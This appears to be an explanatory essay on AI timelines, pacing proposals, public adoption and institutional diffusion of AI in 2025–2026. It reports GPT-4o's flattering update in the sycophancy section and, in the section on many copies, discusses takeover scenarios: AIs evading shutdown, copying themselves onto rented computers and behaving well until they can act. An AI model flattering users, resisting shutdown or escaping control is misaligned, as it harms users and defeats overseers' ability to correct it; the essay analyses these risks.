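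The August update changed little, but on November 10 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

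The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

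This is better evidence than a staff survey, but far from conclusive. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up AI research 1.7-fold, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Until then, the real world had seemed to be behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Those percentages average many measures, whereas the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up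 AI research, but that speed-up is what drives the feedback loop.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either AI research has accelerated much more than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high. They looked for a fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model was so wrong about the three months after August that its dates can't be relied on to the nearest month, though several cruder methods also point to 2027.

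### Evidence on pace, and what could slow it

METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported a doubling time of about 110 days. The best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks that are mostly about software and have checkable answers.

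At that rate, going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. Kokotajlo's one-year bar would take somewhat longer to reach, because it requires success 80% of the time. An automated coder would therefore arrive in 2027 only if the trend became steeper, as the loop implies it should, or if the bar were lower.

Research also speeds up less than coding does. Suppose half of a research project is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. AI that codes 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Adding AI programmers doesn't add chips to run experiments on. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is therefore a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

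Better research taste can reduce the effect of a chip shortage, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs to run fewer of them. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Because of this evaluation, Lifland now assumes that AI's research taste improves slightly faster than previously modeled. If the result holds in real laboratories, a shortage of chips will slow the loop less than it would if AI could only write code.

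AI's progress on easily measured skills might not carry over to skills that are hard to measure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two kinds of judgement that research needs. The first is knowing whether a trick that works in a small experiment will also work at full scale, which AI can practise because the answer arrives quickly. The second is knowing whether a higher test score means a better AI, which is hard to measure and easy to game. In the post's version of the AI Futures Model, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations a year (at the 2025 pace of progress). If the second improves by only 0.5, that AI arrives in February 2029. Slow progress on one hard-to-measure skill could therefore add 20 months, though the 0.5 is an assumption.

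Data could also run short. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would probably lengthen the timelines a little, especially if AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data. In an essay that ronbodkin quotes, Tom Reed argues that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will appear only once people use AI throughout the economy. If that's right, slow public uptake would slow the rise in capability as well as the spread of its effects. The scenario in *AI 2027*, where an AI becomes superintelligent inside one company, would then be much too fast.

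Some corrections to the model lengthen takeoff and others shorten it. In August the AI Futures Project began counting the time needed to retrain an AI before a better algorithm helps, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has slow steps that nobody has thought of. But the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips. Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, and Lifland shortens the model's takeoff for a similar reason.

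Lifland's own forecast in August, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, had a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, well above the nine months in *AI 2027*. Its 80th percentile was about ten years, which implies a one-in-five chance that superintelligence arrives more than about a decade after AI takes over coding.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

An AI might not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. If so, the first interval could end at about the point when the AI Futures Model forecasts AIs that can do the work of researchers and experts, rather than at superintelligence.

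The argument depends on the fact that training an AI costs far more than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. Then the computing power that trained it could instead pay for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of work, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. These copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

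Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036, with the training budgets of that time. A company that built one in 2027 would probably have a much smaller budget. If training took $10^{26}$ operations, to use an illustrative figure, the same computing power could run about 30,000 copies for a year, based on Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each copy needs. That would be too few to give the AIs an advantage in numbers.

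That figure understates what a company could do because it counts only the computing power used in one training run. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, enough to run ten copies. The 200,000 chips in Yudkowsky and Soares's story could therefore run two million copies at once, close to Kokotajlo's picture of companies running a million copies of each top AI. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million such chips, all working at full capacity.

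If human-level AI arrives in 2027, it will probably start with millions of copies at most. That is enough to staff a research department and might be enough to break into computers, but the number of copies would have to grow before the argument from sheer numbers applied. Growth takes time, money and chips that other people also want, though it might still be quick, since much of it could come from better software.

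Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that all the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate in doing so. If the copies have different goals, or many of them side with people, their number matters much less. People could also switch off the servers, though Karnofsky replies that a large population of AIs could probably find computers that were safe from shutdown, for example by persuading people to rent them. Success would then depend on gaining access to such computers as well as on numbers.

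### What a delay buys

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as the technology allowed, so any deliberate delay has to be added to its dates.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow the growth of capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model),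 and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying training by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because researchers keep running experiments with the help of existing models during the delay, so the training run starts with better methods than it would have had in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this accumulated progress an "algorithmic overhang".

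Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, because a product released six weeks late can lose customers even if the underlying research has lost only a few days.

Amodei's other proposal acts on the loop directly. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland used it to estimate the effect on earlier milestones:

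| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Making researchers wait before using each new model delays progress by more than the length of the waits, because the delays compound. With weaker AI help, researchers take longer to build the next model, which in turn delays the one after it. The total delay stays modest because researchers can keep working during each wait. They use the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

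Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that a 60-day wait provides about four months. Lifland also calls the assumptions behind the 60 to 90 day estimate generous, since they have the rule start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Both estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and that model failed to anticipate the acceleration at Anthropic. But the model would have to be too low by a factor of three for a 60-day wait to provide a year.

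The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he adds that the 14-day promise amounts to slowing to 85 km/h.

Other proposals involve longer waits or different limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested letting companies use AIs for AI research only if those AIs were trained at least nine months earlier. Lifland also favours capping the computing power that companies may use for research, which would slow experiments as well as training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to push pretraining past certain measured limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis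 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other options, partly because companies could game the measurement.

According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would use an international agreement to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028. Plan A would therefore add about twelve years, compared with months for the waiting periods and days for the training delay.

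Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether so much time is necessary. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would fall behind if it delayed that long alone. Reaching a deal with China is therefore the main obstacle to any delay longer than a few months. Lifland would pause research immediately, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious, and would resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

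Delaying superintelligence by twelve years wouldn't necessarily delay a catastrophe by as long. People would keep adopting weaker AI and building robots in the meantime, so a misaligned superintelligence that arrived in 2040 might need much less time to act than one that arrived in 2028. The risk would also depend on how much computing power was available and how it was used. Karnofsky considers a world with plenty of computing power that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs, which he describes, quoting Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped there could copy itself onto rented computers with little competition for them.

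## How fast people get and use new AI systems

Slowing AI research wouldn't stop people from adopting existing AI, which they are doing quickly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October, 900 million in February 2026 and nearly a billion in July. If "reached" means "uses AI every week", ChatGPT reached a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, in the winter of 2025–26, a little over three years after its release.

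The number of users shows how many people an AI could talk to, and how many would get a new AI if a company replaced the old one. By itself, it is weak evidence of danger, since asking a chatbot for recipes does not give it power over the person asking.

### How many people use AI

Several reports that ChatGPT has "a billion users" measure different things. eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* (2026) cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, of how many people opened the phone app at least once in May 2026. This excludes people who use only the website, but includes more occasional users than a weekly count would. CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users* gives the company's figure without saying what period it covers. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers only to more than a billion people.

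OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers growth by region up to June, has the clearest definition of an active user. It defines one as an adult with an individual account who has sent a message in the past seven days. Someone with two accounts might count twice, and someone who uses ChatGPT only through an employer's account would not count.

ChatGPT's growth has slowed. Its weekly users doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then grew by an eighth in the next four months and by about a ninth in the five after that. Over those last nine months, it gained 20 to 25 million weekly users a month. At that pace, ChatGPT would reach half of humanity between 2037 and 2039. Use of AI as a whole is probably growing faster, because competitors are catching up. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that monthly users of Google's Gemini rose by about 30%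 between August and November 2025, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. But adding the companies' totals would overstate the number of people using AI, because many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

The same analysis forecasts that more of the growth will come from outside the United States, and OpenAI's June data fit that forecast. Since July 2023, ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index. These are relative growth rates, which tend to be highest where few people used ChatGPT at the start. A country where use rises from 1% to 5% of the population has grown fivefold, while one that rises from 20% to 50% has grown only two and a half times but added a much larger share of its people. OpenAI also reports that parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa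 Rica rising most in its ranking in the second quarter of 2026. That ranking compares messages per person, so a country can rise because its existing users write more.

International comparisons by other organisations also find large differences. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which adoption varied widely, although optimism about AI outweighed concern overall. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web-traffic estimates to count unique monthly visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as a share of the whole population. Across the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, the average share rose from 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%. The method misses AI built into other software and depends on the accuracy of one company's traffic estimates.

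Some published rates of AI use are too high to describe whole populations. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that chatbot use in "emerging markets" reached 74% in 2025, compared with 40% in the United States. If 74% of all people in the world's poorer countries used chatbots, there would be several billion users. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, with data up to October 2025, counts just over a billion people using AI each month. The people Google and Ipsos surveyed must have had much better internet access than others in their countries, or else many had tried a chatbot once and were counted as users.

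Americans get surveyed more often than anyone else. According to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), half of US adults used an AI service in a given week in March. The pollster ran that survey with the research organisation Epoch AI. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, compared it with another in August. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) used other questions, and got other answers:

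| Source and date | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, January 2026 | Everyone in partnership countries, on average | Visiting one of three chatbot sites that month | 28% |
| Edison Research at SSRS, May 2026 | US adults | Using a chatbot weekly | 65% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | Using an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Using a chatbot daily | 24% |
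| NORC, November 2025 | US adults | Using AI daily for personal activities | 21% |
| Edelman, March 2026 | US adults | Using AI at least six days a week | 8% |
| Edelman, August 2026 | US adults | Using AI at least six days a week | 19% |

Pew's 24% and Edelman's 8% are the hardest to reconcile, because the two surveys took place less than two weeks apart. The wording probably explains most of the gap. Pew asked people about their habits and offered "about once a day" as one of the choices. The detailed results published by Ipsos (2026) show how many days people had used AI, among those who had used it in the past week: 34% had used it on one day, 49% on two to five days and 16% nearly every day. Half of adults had used AI that week, so the 16% amount to 8% of all adults. An office worker who opens a chatbot every weekday could truthfully answer "daily" to Pew and "five days" to Ipsos, and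 so would not be counted in the 8%.

Adoption estimates can depend even more on what is counted when the users are organisations. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one survey in which 18% of American firms had adopted AI and another in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had.

The number of people using AI and how often they use it can also change separately. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes a Microsoft report from September that tracks generative AI across 147 economies. Edelman found that near-daily use in the United States more than doubled between March and August. Both the stall and the increase could be real if few new people are starting to use AI while existing users are using it more often. OpenAI similarly found that ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the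 start, though that figure excludes people who sent nothing for 28 days after creating an account.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Uptake is slow while few people have the technology, speeds up as they show it to others, and slows again when most of the people who would ever want it already have it. The logistic curve describes this:

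$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - s_0}{s_0}\, e^{-rt}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the share of people using the technology at the start, $s(t)$ is the share after $t$ months, $K$ is the ceiling, and $r$ sets how fast the share grows while it is still small. Growth is fastest when the share is half of $K$.

Edelman's two figures, 8% in March and 19% in August, are enough to work out $r$ for any ceiling somebody cares to assume. With percentages and a gap of five months,

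$$r = \frac{1}{5} \ln \frac{19\,(K - 8)}{8\,(K - 19)}$$

and the wait after August until half of US adults use AI nearly every day is

$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{r} \ln \frac{50\,(K - 19)}{19\,(K - 50)}$$

If everyone may eventually use AI nearly every day, $K$ is 100, $r$ is about 0.198 a month and the wait is about 7 months. Other ceilings give quite different answers:

| Assumed ceiling | October 2026 | December 2026 | Half of US adults |
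|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 34% | About 7 months after August 2026 |
| 60% | 25% | 32% | About 11 months after August 2026 |
| 40% | 24% | 29% | Never |

All three curves fit the two polls exactly. In October the curves were still only two percentage points apart, which is about the margin of error for a poll of 2,000 people. Such a poll could not have shown whether almost every American would come to use AI daily or most never would.

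The poll taken that month can't settle the question for another reason. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the October survey as the first in a monthly series and warns that several questions have changed. People who use AI six days a week can now answer only "5 or more days", so the new results can't be compared exactly with Edelman's six days a week.

Small changes in the data also shift the dates. Edelman's headline gives the gap as "six months" rather than five, which would lengthen the two waits to about 9 and 13 months. If the true shares were 9% and 17.5%, which sampling error allows, the 7-month wait would become 10 months. NORC found slower growth from a higher base, with daily personal use rising from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November. Under the same formula, NORC's first and last figures imply that half of Americans will use AI daily by about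 June 2027 if use can eventually reach 100%, or by early 2028 if it levels off at 60%.

Two surveys found that weekly AI use rose from 52% to 65% by May 2026, but they give different dates for the 52%. Edison Research at SSRS dates it to February 2026, while *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) dates it to early 2025. The two 65% figures may not be independent. Assuming no ceiling on use, if the rise took three months, 95% of American adults will use AI weekly about 13 months after May 2026. If it took 15 months, reaching 95% will take more than five years.

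Extrapolating from ChatGPT's early growth would have overestimated its later use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later, in the spring of 2025. Electricity and the telephone took decades to spread that widely. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, would have predicted about 60% by that autumn. When Epoch AI polled registered voters late that year, about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of data, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points.

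Daily AI use in America could level off at a high or low share of adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and over. Older people may be a few years behind, as many were with smartphones, or they may never see the point. Rainie and Anderson found that 16% of Americans expect AI never to affect them significantly, but 49% of adults without jobs already use it every week, so people don't need an employer to push them. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports growth from a third of adults in 2024, though the survey's wording changed in between.

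Internet access sets a firmer limit on how many people worldwide can use AI. DataReportal counts more than 6 billion internet users, which leaves up to 2.3 billion people offline, or more than a quarter of humanity. Half of humanity could use AI without anyone new coming online, but only if about seven in ten internet users adopted it. AI use can't reach 95% of humanity until nearly 1.9 billion more people are connected, and even then the users would have to include small children.

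That limit can rise as governments and companies extend networks. But laying cables, building masts and selling phones to people who can't easily afford them takes years, and better AI would not obviously make it much quicker. So anyone who forecasts that AI will affect 95% of humanity within a year or two must assume that it will affect some people who don't use it.

### Replacing an AI that people already use

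Getting a billion people to start using a chatbot took more than three years. Switching those people to a new model takes days, because they keep using the same app and don't have to decide anything.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and took about another day to return all users to the previous version.

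OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but together they seem to have made the model more flattering. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

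This was mild misalignment, because the model was optimizing for approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. ChatGPT then had at least 400 million weekly users, about 5% of humanity. Not all of them would have opened it during those few days, but the update reached a large share of them before OpenAI decided it was a mistake. The same error today would reach up to a billion people within a week. Far fewer would be harmed, since flattery is unlikely to hurt anyone in most conversations.

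Copies of one model can fail together because they are the same program with the same weights. Suppose a thousand human advisers each have a 1% chance of giving terrible advice on a particular day, and their mistakes are independent. On an average day, ten of them do it. The chance that all of them do it on the same day is

$$0.01^{1000} = 10^{-2000}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. Now replace the advisers with a thousand copies of an AI that has a 1% chance each day of receiving a faulty update. The average amount of bad advice is the same, ten cases a day, but it arrives as 99 good days and then one day on which every copy is wrong. A society that copes easily with the advisers might not cope with that.

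Real copies are less uniform than this. They have different conversations, and a flaw may appear in only some of them, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Companies also run several models at once, and an error in one company's update needn't affect its competitors. But similarity would help a misaligned AI that was trying to coordinate. Its copies could respond in the same way to the same public event without exchanging messages, because they reason alike.

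The effect of an update also depends on how much people rely on the system it replaces. Among the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. A bad update could affect these people much more than someone who uses AI once a week to check a spelling.

Fast replacement also helps developers fix problems. If OpenAI had needed months to change the model back, the flattery would have lasted for months. But the recall worked because users noticed the problem and complained, and because GPT-4o could not prevent its own withdrawal. Users would have no reason to complain about an AI that behaved well until it had an opportunity to act.

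### Models that the public can't use

Uptake figures describe only public deployment, and a company may use a model internally long before customers see it.

Keeping a model from the public can mean restricting only some of its uses. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released its newest model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it. These restrictions would still allow a billion people to talk to the underlying model.

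AI companies may not release stronger models for a while. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

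Whether that would lengthen the time to a catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. It should help where the danger comes from the public having the model, for example because criminals misuse it, or because people and institutions gradually come to rely on it for decisions they ought to make themselves. Better misuse filters address criminal misuse, but not the danger from a model that has goals of its own.

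Withholding a model from public release helps much less against a takeover that starts inside the company. In *AI 2027*, cancelling Agent-5's public release would not have postponed the loss of control, which came months earlier. Clymer's U3 never had a public release. Anthropic said in its response to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

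Secrecy could make the danger harder to notice, because a company has far fewer people than the public to spot a problem. As an invented example, suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of a million. A company whose 5,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day would see it about once every ten days, and might dismiss it as a glitch. A public service with a billion conversations a day would produce a thousand cases daily, and some users would publish theirs. But outsiders would also be exposed to whatever the model did in those cases. Giving access to a limited number of independent testers would catch some of the same problems with less exposure.

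Keeping its best model from customers could also speed up or slow down a company's research. The company could run experiments on the chips that would have served customers, so it might improve the model faster. But it would earn less and have less to spend on new chips, and if Reed is right about the need for real-world data, it would also have less to train on. A company that wanted to slow the dangerous part of the research directly would restrict what the model does internally, as Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to do for capabilities research.

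Withholding a model can delay its effects on the public, but it doesn't make them arrive gradually after release, because people keep signing up for the older models during the wait. If ChatGPT kept gaining 20 to 25 million weekly users a month and OpenAI held its next model back for a year, another 240 to 300 million people would be using ChatGPT when the model came out. Users would also miss the intermediate models, as would people trying to learn from experience how such systems fail.

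## How fast institutions hand work and decisions to AI

An AI's decisions can affect people who have never used AI. Suppose 50 officials run a benefits system for 10 million claimants and let an AI decide who gets paid. A survey of AI use would count the 50 officials as users, but the AI's decisions would affect all 10 million claimants.

This effect is larger for national governments. An AI that made the important decisions in the governments of the United States and China would govern about a fifth of humanity. If it did so in the seven most populous countries, it would govern about half. At its recent rate of growth, ChatGPT won't have that many weekly users until the late 2030s.

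An official can give an AI more or less authority by asking it to draft a letter, approving its recommendations one by one, or letting it decide alone. The AI's influence is hardest to judge from outside when an official approves its recommendations. Someone who approves 400 a day has little more than a minute for each, and may in effect be leaving the decisions to the AI. Most adoption surveys ask whether an organisation uses AI, which doesn't reveal how much authority it has handed over.

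### The argument that institutions will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a method has little effect until someone builds a product with it and people change how they work to use it.

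The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention (a new AI method), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use the product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, which may require new laws and new kinds of organisation). Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and full adaptation would bring "extreme personalization", presumably software that fits each user.

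Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to try on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

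In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest in fields where errors do serious harm. Their earlier research listed about 50 ways that software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as criminal risk scoring. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

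The list of 50 uses is less reassuring in one respect, because it shows that courts and welfare agencies were willing to let software influence decisions about people's lives but were slow to upgrade it. An office that already follows a score might find it easy to follow one from a better model.

Electrification is the main example in Beger's *The Installation Trap* of a technology that raised productivity only after organisations had rebuilt themselves around it. Electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, but productivity growth barely changed until after 1919, when it rose to 5.3% a year. Most owners had replaced the steam engine but kept the central shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The gains came when they redesigned the factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training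 people differently.

By 1919, a failure of the electricity supply would have stopped about half the machinery in American factories, although electrification had hardly raised productivity. An institution could similarly come to depend on AI years before its accounts showed any gain.

Other technologies spread slowly too. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Chatbots spread decades faster than that average, since people in most countries could use one within months of ChatGPT's release. But the study's lag covers only the time until a country adopts a technology, and heavy use can take much longer.

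Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, gives the example of hybrid corn. The first company to sell the seed opened in 1926, but farmers took until 1945 to plant 90% of the American Corn Belt with it, even though it was plainly better and they didn't have to rebuild their farms to use it. Early AI use showed a similar gap between trying the technology and relying on it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

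### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, which can't redesign a factory, an AI might be able to redesign the office that adopts it. It could read the company's files, interview the staff, rewrite the old software and teach people to use the new system. AI companies already pay people to do this sort of work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If AI could do those engineers' jobs, thousands of companies could have the same help at once.

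Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the most persistent obstacles lie outside the AI, so no improvement in its design can remove them. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology because institutions have failed to modernise it, at enormous cost. How much time self-installing AI would save therefore depends on how much of the delay is technical. Most of the delay could be technical in a software company, but in a court it comes from statutes and appeals, so AI might save very little time there.

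But the guide also gives an example of AI use growing quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, and use rose dramatically because the default had changed, not because people had changed their habits. Suppliers may be able to make similar changes to AI systems that institutions have already installed, so the AI's role could grow without anyone deciding that it should.

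Competition might also replace slow institutions without making any of them faster. The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accuses commentators of confusing a technology that improves itself with adoption that speeds itself up. The post's title also refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms drive out old ones. A company that starts out with AI has no existing processes to redesign. If such companies can undercut older firms, the pace of change depends on how quickly the older firms lose their customers. This applies only to markets, because public bodies such as tax offices have no competitors.

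Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rushing can be a losing strategy even in markets. Waymo introduced its self-driving cars cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. These cases are decent evidence about businesses whose failures are visible and that regulators can shut down. Armed forces often meet neither condition, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis.

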